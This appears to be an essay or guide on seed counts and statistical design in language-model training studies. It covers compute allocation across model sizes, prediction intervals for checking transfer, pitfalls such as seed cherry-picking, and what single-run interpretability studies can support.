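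*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) studied the same choice for loss. They collected results from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, each predicting a large model's loss from smaller ones. Other things being equal, predictions were better when the models used for the fit included some close to the target in size. But loss can vary by up to 4% between seeds, and one anomalous model could ruin a fit, so several small models were sometimes more useful than one large one. A design with one run per size is therefore fragile, even when only the large model matters.

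### The classical allocation rule

Suppose the claim covers several sizes equally, such as the typical formation time at each. Survey statisticians have a standard rule for this. If size i has spread s_i and each run costs c_i, the variances of the averages have the smallest possible sum when

n_i ∝ s_i/√c_i

One more run at size i lowers the variance of that size's average by about s_i²/n_i², or s_i²/(n_i² × c_i) per FLOP. If this reduction per FLOP were larger at one size than at another, moving compute to the size with the larger reduction would help. The best allocation therefore makes the reductions per FLOP equal, which gives the rule.

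A model that needs 100 times as much compute per run should therefore get a tenth as many runs, if the spread across seeds is the same at both sizes. It will still use ten times as much compute in total. At 10 billion tokens per run, the numbers of runs for 70M, 410M and 6.9B models should be in a ratio of about 30 to 12 to 3. A total budget of 10^21 FLOP would cover 18, 7 and 1.8 runs, respectively.

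The rule fails when the large model is the target, because it gives a precise average at 70M the same value as one at 6.9B and leaves out transfer error. If the researcher cares only about 6.9B, the small runs are useful only for estimating the spread and the trend with size.

The allocation rule also works for estimating a trend if each s_i is multiplied by the absolute value of its weight in the forecast. For example, extending a straight line (in logs) through the 70M and 410M averages gives a forecast for 6.9B of 2.6 times the 410M average minus 1.6 times the 70M average. These weights change the best ratio of 70M to 410M runs from about 5:2 to 3:2. The forecast still assumes that the trend is a straight line up to 6.9B.

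### A plan for 10^21 FLOP

The plan below is for a structure that should form within the first few billion tokens. Every run stops at 10 billion.

| Model size | Runs | FLOP | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30 | 1.3 × 10^20 | Share of runs that form the structure, shape of the distribution, trend with size |
| 410M | 12 | 3.0 × 10^20 | Typical time and spread |
| 6.9B | 1 | 4.1 × 10^20 | Check on transfer |
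| Total | 43 | 8.4 × 10^20 | |
| Reserve | 6 more at 410M | 1.5 × 10^20 | Depends on the first results |

The numbers of runs at 70M and 410M follow the classical rule. The rule would give three runs at 6.9B, but those alone would exceed the budget.

The plan is tighter in GPU time because small models use the chips less efficiently. At the speeds reported for Pythia, the 43 runs take about 2,650 of the budget's 2,700 A100-hours, which leaves almost no reserve. Cutting the 70M runs from 30 to 10 would free enough time for four more runs at 410M.

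The single large run can't show how much 6.9B models vary, but it can show whether the 410M results carry over. The right tool is a prediction interval, the range in which one further run should fall 95% of the time if it behaves like the others:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new run's own variation, and the 1/n accounts for the uncertainty in the average. With 12 runs, t is 2.20, so if s is 0.06, the interval extends 0.137 log units either way, a factor of 1.37. If the 410M models form the structure at step 1,000 on average, a 6.9B run that forms it before step 730 or after step 1,370 suggests either an effect of scale or an outlier run.

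The forecast from the 70M and 410M trend can help explain such a result. Its prediction interval extends a factor of about 1.43 above and below the forecast. If a large run is consistent with the trend but not with the 410M average, that suggests a regular effect of size. If it is consistent with neither, the run is an outlier or the trend changes at larger sizes.

A large run that falls inside the interval is only weak evidence that the true times are the same. If they differed by a factor of 1.3, the run would still fall inside more often than not, and the factor would have to be about 1.55 for the test to detect the difference 80% of the time. Adding more small runs barely narrows the interval. With 18 runs at 410M it shrinks from 1.37 to 1.35, and even with an unlimited number it would be 1.31, because nearly all of its width comes from the one large run.

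The interval also assumes that 6.9B models vary as much as 410M models. They probably vary somewhat less, at least in their predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between models in public families falls slowly with size, as N^(−0.12) to N^(−0.20). Their measure behaves like a variance, so going from 410M to 6.9B would cut the equivalent standard deviation by 15% to 25%. If formation times followed the same pattern, the interval would be slightly too wide.

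Delphi, a suite of openly released models from the Marin Community, used a similar design at a much larger scale. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that it has 81 runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, three seeds each at 10^21 and 10^22, and one run at 10^23. Before training the largest model, the team registered a forecast that came within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the information page for one of the models. This is strong evidence that many small runs can predict a large model's loss, but loss is far smoother than the formation of a single structure.

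### Spending the reserve

The reserve should go wherever the first 43 runs leave the most doubt, and the rule for allocating it might be written in advance. If all the 410M runs form the structure and the large run falls inside the prediction interval, the study stops. If some 410M runs never form it, the reserve goes to six more 410M runs. If the large run falls outside the interval, the reserve goes to a second 6.9B seed, which it can train for almost 4 billion tokens.

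A second seed at the larger size is the best way to tell a scale effect from an outlier, as long as the first large run formed the structure well before 4 billion tokens. If both large runs are late by a similar amount, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Assuming equal spreads, their average needs to differ from the 410M average by a factor of only 1.26 to be significant.

Adding seeds takes more care when comparing two recipes. If a researcher tests at the 5% level, adds runs when the result isn't significant, and tests again, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. With five evenly spaced tests, it rises to about 14%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% between the tests, for example by testing at 1% after 12 runs per recipe and at 4% after 18.

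*AdaStop* (2023) automates this for reinforcement-learning agents. It runs each agent a few times and applies a permutation test, which compares the observed difference in scores with the differences that appear when the scores are shuffled between agents. If the test is inconclusive, it adds more runs and tests again. The procedure accounts for this repeated testing and for comparisons among several agents, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the number of seeds in advance.

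Choosing the specific seeds in advance also helps, because readers can then rule out that the published seeds were picked for their results. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), which compares optimisers, chose three core seeds before its first multi-seed comparisons and four more before its main ones, and selected none afterwards from a larger pool.

### If only some runs form the structure

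When the outcome is bimodal, the 6.9B run is a poor use of the budget because it adds only one success or failure. If 70% of 410M runs succeed, a 6.9B run would fail 30% of the time even if size had no effect.

Dropping the large run leaves enough budget for 30 runs at 70M and 29 at 410M, with six in reserve. That many runs can distinguish a 30% success rate at one size from a 70% rate at the other. The conclusions apply only to models up to 410M, because the success rate may change again at larger sizes.

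If small models can't form the structure being studied, the experiment needs to start differently, with one pilot run at each of 70M, 160M, 410M and 1.4B. These four runs take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about an eighth of the budget. If only the 1.4B model forms the structure, the rest of the budget is enough for five more runs at that size and one at 6.9B. The prediction interval from the six 1.4B runs is a factor of 1.47 either way, so the check on transfer is cruder but still possible.

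If the structure appears only at 6.9B, the budget covers only two runs. That is enough to describe those two models in detail, but it gives almost no information about the training recipe. Training a smaller model for longer might be a better use of the money, since the structure may form in that model after 10 billion tokens.

### Reusing public suites

The ten public Pythia runs at 410M took about 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than seven times the budget in the plan. *Start Making Sense(s)* needed no new training. It based its main analysis on the original Pythia release and used the extra seeds to test whether the results were robust.

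A researcher who uses the public runs gives up control over the recipe and the checkpoints. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which adds an error of 0.087 log units to the estimated formation time of any structure that forms in that interval. That error is larger than the assumed seed spread of 0.06, so the public runs can't replace the 12 runs at 410M if the structure is an induction head. For a structure that forms just after step 5,000, the error is only 0.023, and the public runs would work well.

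Public runs can also have defects. Michaelov and colleagues left out one of the five public GPT-2 Medium seeds because of a known problem, and used the same four seeds for GPT-2 Small. Since everyone downloads the same runs, several papers that agree about PolyPythias at 410M still provide evidence from only ten runs in total.

A researcher may be able to use an existing Delphi model as the large run. Delphi includes a 6.7B model trained on 7 billion tokens, which is close to the large run in the plan, and the wider release has intermediate checkpoints. The researcher would have to train the small models with Delphi's recipe to make the results comparable.

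### Studying one seed closely

Detailed analysis often takes more of a researcher's time than training does. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained four seeds of a 3-million-parameter transformer but did most of their analysis on one. For each token in context, they estimated whether each of the model's 16 attention heads helped or hindered the prediction. At several points in training, they plotted the tokens, placing those with similar patterns close together.

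As the induction circuit formed, mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500, tokens that continue a repeated pattern separated from the rest. The plots also showed a cluster the team hadn't known about, made up of space tokens arranged by how many spaces came before them. The other three seeds had similar plots, although different heads were responsible.

Training four seeds of such a small model takes almost no compute, so this approach mainly saves analysis. Its weakness is that the first seed determines what the researcher looks for in the others, so a structure that appears only in the third might go unnoticed. The first seed also can't count as a test of the cluster of spaces, because it suggested the cluster in the first place. The other three seeds are independent confirmations, but they are compatible with the cluster being absent from up to 63% of runs.

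### Putting many experiments in one run

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) ran ten experiments in one 1.5B-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. Most replaced a little of the training text, for instance with facts about invented people or maths problems. Together they changed 1.8% of the data. Ten separate runs would have taken about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, and the shared run took a tenth of that.

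Experiments that share a training run may affect one another. To check for this, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained an existing checkpoint on the data from one experiment at a time and measured the outcomes of all of them. They first tried the method on benchmarks, where they expected overlap, and training on the answers to ARC-Easy did raise accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, though the method didn't suit the one on verbatim memorisation. The shared run also reproduced the results of five earlier studies.

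This check comes too late in training to be useful for formation times. The checkpoint had already been trained on 210 billion tokens, so the check can't detect interactions in the first few billion, when induction heads form. The method is also limited to small changes in the data, because a new batch size or learning rate would affect every experiment in the run.

Combining ten experiments in one training run does not add any seeds. The experiments share one set of initial weights and one data order, so an outlier run could distort all ten results. The approach suits a researcher who has many questions about data and enough compute for one large run. Repeating that run with a second seed would replicate all ten experiments for the compute of one additional run.

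### Estimating noise from neighbouring checkpoints

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate seed noise without training more seeds. They trained ten 1B models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, then compared the spread between models with the fluctuations across the last few checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds. Across benchmarks, the fluctuations explained 82% of the variation in noise from initial weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order.

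This is a good way to identify noisy benchmarks, but it doesn't directly give the s in a sample-size formula, because the two kinds of noise can rise and fall together while one is always twice as large as the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, also warns against using fluctuations between steps for this purpose.

Heineman and colleagues tested the shortcut on benchmark scores, and there is no obvious way to extend it to formation times. A run provides scores from many late checkpoints but only one formation time for each structure. Fluctuations in the prefix-matching score can show how much measurement noise affects that time, but not whether another seed would have formed the head 500 steps later.

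### Common failures

Adding seeds until the result looks good is hard to spot in a finished paper. The usual signs are seed counts that vary between comparisons without a stated reason, and several p-values just below 0.05. The best defence is a dated stopping rule written before the first run.

Picking the best seed can make a recipe appear to train faster than it does. In *The FID Lottery*, the fastest run of the largest image generator reached in 1 million steps the quality that the slowest run, with the same recipe, reached in 2 million. For the smallest model, the fastest run was 1.25 times as fast as the slowest. A claim that a new recipe trains 1.3 times as fast is therefore suspect if it comes from one run of each recipe, and more so if the new recipe's run was the best of several seeds.

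A bug can make changing the seed have no effect. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), the code never passed the seed to the part that samples the training data, so for five of the algorithms every seed produced identical weight updates. Results that agree to the last digit are a sign of this bug. After finding it, the team retrained all five at 1.5B with three working seeds each. Comparing the initial weights and first batch of two runs before launching the rest takes a few minutes and would catch this.

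Removing runs after seeing the results makes a recipe look more consistent than it is. A sign of this is that a paper reports fewer runs than the researchers launched, or doesn't say how many they launched. Researchers can fairly exclude a run because of a documented fault unrelated to the outcome, but not because its formation time is inconvenient.

A more mundane mistake is to save the large model less often than the small ones because its checkpoints take up more space. If its checkpoints come at steps 1,000 and 2,000 and the structure forms just after the first, a threshold rule puts its formation at step 2,000. The checkpoint spacing, rather than scale, causes this apparent twofold delay, which is well outside the 1.37-fold interval. Any shift no larger than the gap between checkpoints may be the result of this mistake.

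## What a single-seed study can and cannot support

Papers about large models usually report one training run per model. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) calls repeated seeds uncommon in pretraining comparisons at its scale, and cites two recent studies of 1B to 8B models that ran each method once. In research on models' internals, most circuit analyses also examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint, according to Biderman and colleagues. Single-run papers can still provide good evidence, but only for some kinds of claim.

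### Claims that one run can support

A single-seed study can support an existence claim, which needs only one example. If one trained model contains an attention head that copies repeated text, models can contain such heads, even if later runs produce none. The measurement could be wrong, but the researcher can check it on the same model.

One run can also refute a universal claim. Researchers often identify an induction circuit by testing which heads attend to the token that should come next, which suggests that heads failing the test play no part. Xu found that the test missed part of the circuit in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token). One head attended to earlier copies of the current token throughout training and never passed the test. Switching it off lowered accuracy on repeated patterns by 3.2 percentage points, from a baseline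 of only 4–5%, while switching off random heads in the same layer lowered it by about 0.5 points.

Some studies also concern one particular model. Someone who relies on a model wants to know what that model does, and training it again would produce a different one. Trott accepts that such research need not generalise, but argues that most interpretability research is meant to find circuits that many models share.

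Finally, one run per recipe can reveal an effect much larger than a between-seed spread known from elsewhere. If that spread is s, two single runs have to differ by more than

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With the pooled spread of about 10% for induction heads, one formation time has to be at least 1.3 times the other. If the true spread is 17%, the top of that estimate's interval, the ratio has to be about 1.5. A doubling would pass either way, and a 20% delay would fail either way. The borrowed spread has to come from a similar recipe, and neither run can be an outlier, which nobody can check with one run of each.

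### Claims that need more runs

A single run gives no estimate of the spread between seeds and almost no information about the success rate. One success doesn't show that a recipe always works, since a recipe that usually fails can still succeed once.

Single runs mislead most often when the differences between recipes are small. The study of orthogonality constraints trained most of its models with three seeds. At two of three training lengths, one setting of the constraint raised the loss with some seeds and lowered it with others. Another setting was worse with every seed at all three lengths. With only one seed, both results could have seemed equally reliable. In one 1.3B configuration, two seeds trained normally, but seed 42, which the team used for most of its tuning, diverged. Someone who ran only seed 42 might have concluded that the configuration doesn't work, and someone who ran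 only one of the others would have missed the risk of divergence.

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found similar reversals in 154M-parameter models trained on artificial sequences before natural language. It repeated identical setups three times, and in some, the artificial data helped in one run and hurt in another. One setup consistently improved results, but a single round of experiments couldn't have identified it.

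In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one training run, added as a control, invalidated five conclusions that the team had already written down. Accuracy differed by 7.7 points between seeds of the same recipe, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the team tested. The team estimates that it would need about 11 seeds per recipe to establish its largest effect, 6.3 points. Other measurements varied little between runs. The model reasoned in Greek in all three, and the average length of its reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. One run would have been enough for these measurements, but the team needed all three to learn that.

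Trends with model size need the same care. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott used the internal representations of nine sizes of Pythia to predict human judgements about ambiguous words. The share of variance explained rose from 0.15 at 14M to 0.52 at 410M and 0.60 at 6.9B, then fell to about 0.57 at 12B. The overall rise is large and spans many sizes. The fall depends on one run at each of two sizes, so it does not show that disambiguation gets worse above 6.9B. If a single-seed curve jumps suddenly, the jump might also come at a different size with another seed, as in the addition and counting experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

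### Three architectures, one run each

Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE through training. The 30 runs it reports are analyses of up to ten checkpoints per model, so they come from only three training runs.

The overlap of about a third between the first heads to pass the induction test and those that passed it at the end is a Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. The published overlaps and circuit sizes imply these head counts:

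| Model | First heads to pass | Later lost | Later gained | Final heads | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

The finding holds for these runs, and the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the test's threshold. But the three similar overlaps have different causes: new heads replaced some early ones in Pythia and OLMoE, while OLMo only gained heads. With so few heads, a single head can also change the index considerably. If OLMoE had kept one more early head in place of a new one, its overlap would have been 0.50. All three runs support the claim that the circuit's membership changed after it formed, but only two support the claim that early heads drop out. An overlap of about a third may not be typical.

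Architecture and seed vary together in this design, which helps with one question and prevents an answer to another. Suppose a measurement varies between recipes with variance R and between seeds of one recipe with variance S. Using three runs to estimate its average across all recipes of this kind gives an error variance of

R + S/3 for three seeds of one recipe

(R + S)/3 for one seed of each of three recipes

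The second is never larger, so for a claim about billion-parameter models in general, Xu's three different models are a better use of three runs than three seeds of Pythia. Agreement between them also makes a fluke less likely. If a change in membership occurred in only a third of such runs, all three would show it just 4% of the time. But rates as low as 37% remain plausible, and that figure assumes the models are a random sample, whereas Xu chose them because their checkpoints were public.

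When the models disagree, the design can't show why. Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. In OLMo, the share of heads acting as sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. In OLMoE, it rose more gradually, from 4% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion and 70% at 838 billion. Xu attributes the difference to architecture, since both models trained on the same kind of data. But Xu compared two recipes with one run of each, and the share might have risen gradually in a second OLMo run with a different seed.

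Xu also found no attention sinks in the first two layers at any checkpoint of any model, and calls this universal and a property of the architecture. The many checkpoints describe each run more completely but add no runs, so the claim rests on three models. Xu notes that earlier researchers saw the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, which brings the total to four. Even with four models, up to 53% of comparable models could be exceptions.

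The paper's limitations section is more cautious than its headings. It says that the findings should be read as "what these specific runs produced" and that the particular heads that join or drop out are expected to depend on the run. Smaller models provide some evidence for this. In Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), six seeds of a 51M model used different heads for the same job. There is also support for the finding that membership changes during training, since the most important heads for a grammatical task changed in all ten 410M Pythia runs.

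### What an intervention adds

Chen and colleagues found that BERT's grammar scores jumped soon after attention heads began to link grammatically related words. They saw this order in all three seeds they ran, but two unrelated events would occur in the same order in three runs a quarter of the time. More seeds could establish the order but not the cause, because the heads might make the higher scores possible, or both might depend on some third development that affects the heads first.

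To separate these explanations, they changed how the heads formed. They trained new models on

ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalises this attention and so suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. Each setting had three seeds. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, with standard errors. In the grammar test, the model picks the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%.

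| Setting | Loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 74% ± 2 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 67% ± 3 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 74% ± 1 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 75% ± 1 |

Three seeds are more than enough to show the effect of suppression on loss. The gap of 0.25 is about ten times the standard deviation of a difference between two single runs, so one run per setting would almost certainly have shown it. The effect on grammar is much less certain. The paper reports it as significant in a one-sided test, although the rounded figures give a p-value slightly above 5%. With one run per setting, the suppressed model would have scored higher on grammar about one time in eight.

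The intervention revealed a link between this attention structure and grammar accuracy, but Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the structure's strength and grammar accuracy among the 25 finished MultiBERTs. The structure may vary too little between seeds to reveal the link, whereas the penalty changed it much more. For a causal claim, three runs of a changed recipe can therefore be more useful than 25 runs of the original.

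An intervention can also change more than the researcher intended. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and in the suppressed models nearby words no longer received most of the attention, so some of the damage may come from losing local context. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related structure could be responsible. They call the attention structure necessary for grammar, which is too strong if they mean all grammar, since the suppressed models still scored 17 points above chance.

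The benefit of brief suppression is the weakest result in the table. Chen and colleagues picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss among several durations, and choosing the best of several makes an advantage look larger than it is. The advantage over ordinary training stopped being significant in longer runs.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied the same approach to induction heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They estimated which training examples contributed most to a head's development in Pythia models from 14M to 160M parameters. Many of these examples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX. The researchers then retrained the models with those examples removed or duplicated, changing at most 10% of the data. Removing the examples delayed the heads or held them back, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. The heads' scores eventually reached similar levels,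 so these examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they did.

Chen, Luo and Pan kept Pythia's original seed and data order in their main experiments. Even a one-weight change early in training can alter a run, so any change to the data might shift the formation time a little. As a control, they therefore also removed or duplicated the same number of random examples, which had almost no effect. This control measures how far an irrelevant change of the same size moves the result. It can't replace a set of independent seeds, but an intervention on a single seed is hard to interpret without it.

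### Particular heads and general mechanisms

Rivière and Trott began with the original 14M Pythia run, where two heads in layer 3 seemed to help the model work out the meaning of ambiguous nouns. Switching them off hurt performance on the task more than switching off other heads in the same layer did. This is good evidence about the heads' role in that run, but across nine more seeds, the leading head was in layer 4 about half the time.

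A claim about "head 2 in layer 3" was unlikely to generalise because, as Trott points out, heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, and nothing in the architecture or data distinguishes head 2 from head 1. One might have expected the layer to recur, since a head's inputs depend on earlier layers, but only the timing recurred in every seed. The safest claim from the original run would have been that some head in the middle layers learns to do this early in training.

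Even the number of heads sufficient for a task can vary with the seed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in seed. The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name. For each model, the study tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads. At a strict threshold, the smallest sufficient set contained two heads in some models and three in others. In one language model, the size of this set went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same.

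Rivière and Trott also compared 14M with 410M, using one run per size for this part of the study. They put extra words between the clue and the ambiguous noun, as in "marinated kind of lamb", and tried verbs as clues. Several heads in the 410M model continued to attend to the clue through all these changes, while none in the 14M model did. They suggest that larger models may have room for more general heads. One run is enough to establish that a 410M model can contain such heads, but not that 410M models usually do or that 14M models never do. Nine more seeds of each size are already public, so repeating these tests on them would require no training.

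### The case for single large runs

Some structures appear only in large models, so training more small ones cannot reveal them. For example, the link between Pythia's arithmetic performance and the frequency of terms in its training data became strong only at 2.8 billion parameters and above. A team that insisted on ten seeds would have enough compute only for smaller models, in which the effect barely exists.

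Running more seeds also leaves less compute for other things, such as tuning. Using the compute for tuning instead, as *SPICE* did, is reasonable when the settings are uncertain, because a badly tuned baseline makes the comparison misleading in every seed. Extra seeds would reduce the noise in that comparison but would not correct the error from poor tuning.

The largest models are often the ones people most want to understand, but they are rarely trained twice. Trott quotes an argument by Chris Olah and colleagues that, if models mostly don't share circuits, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society. A detailed study of one run is the right approach for those models.

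These are good reasons to train one large model, but they don't widen the claims it can support. Trott similarly argues that the shortage of public seeds makes generalisation hard to study but no less important. Researchers can get some of the missing evidence with less compute than repeating the entire run would take.

Publishing checkpoints lets other researchers test the same run with different scores and rules. Xu could compare three models only because their developers had published checkpoints. The schedule matters too, since OLMoE's first public checkpoint came after its induction heads had formed. But finished models from several seeds are enough for some questions, such as whether a head usually sits in the same layer.

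Replicating a smaller version shows whether the result depends on the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* instead repeated one key configuration at 3B. The effect on each category of benchmark task had the same sign in all three seeds. The improvement in word-list recall did not appear in all three, so the paper bases that claim on finding the improvement consistently across combinations of artificial training task and ordinary text. If a team can only repeat small models, the spread between seeds may overstate how much large models vary, because Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' predictions agree more closely late in training. If the structure being studied forms early, the team can also repeat only the first part of the large run.

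Researchers can word a claim to fit the evidence without running more experiments. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines how choices of method change the circuit that researchers find, has an early section on what it does not claim. It makes no claim about scale, giving the reason as "One model, one task."

### A checklist for readers

1. How many models did the team train from scratch for each recipe? Checkpoints, heads, prompts and repeated analyses don't count.
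2. What does the seed change? In *Explanation Multiplicity* it selects the prompts. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, eight extra seeds choose which random heads to switch off as a control. Neither involves another training run.
3. What do the error bars cover? If they come from resampling test questions, they leave out the variation between runs.
4. Is the claim about one model, one recipe or models in general? The title and abstract may go further than the limitations section.
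5. If the paper calls a difference between single runs large, which spread is it comparing the difference with, and did that spread come from a similar recipe? A timing difference also has to be larger than the gap between checkpoints.
6. If the paper compares architectures, could a second seed of either one remove the difference?
7. If it claims a cause, did the researchers change the supposed cause, and did they include a control that made an irrelevant change of the same size?
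8. Does the result depend on a particular head or layer, or would it survive if another head did the same job?
9. How many runs did the team launch, and did it leave any out?

Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B can illustrate the difference in wording. This sentence would claim too much:

> Induction heads form at 6 billion tokens in billion-parameter language models, and most of them later lose the role.

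It treats the first checkpoint that passed as the formation time, and one run as a whole class of models. A sound version keeps the same observations:

In one training run of Pythia 1B, no head passed the induction test at the 1.1-billion-token checkpoint, and five passed at 6.3 billion tokens. Two of those five still passed at the end of training, but these counts may differ for other seeds.
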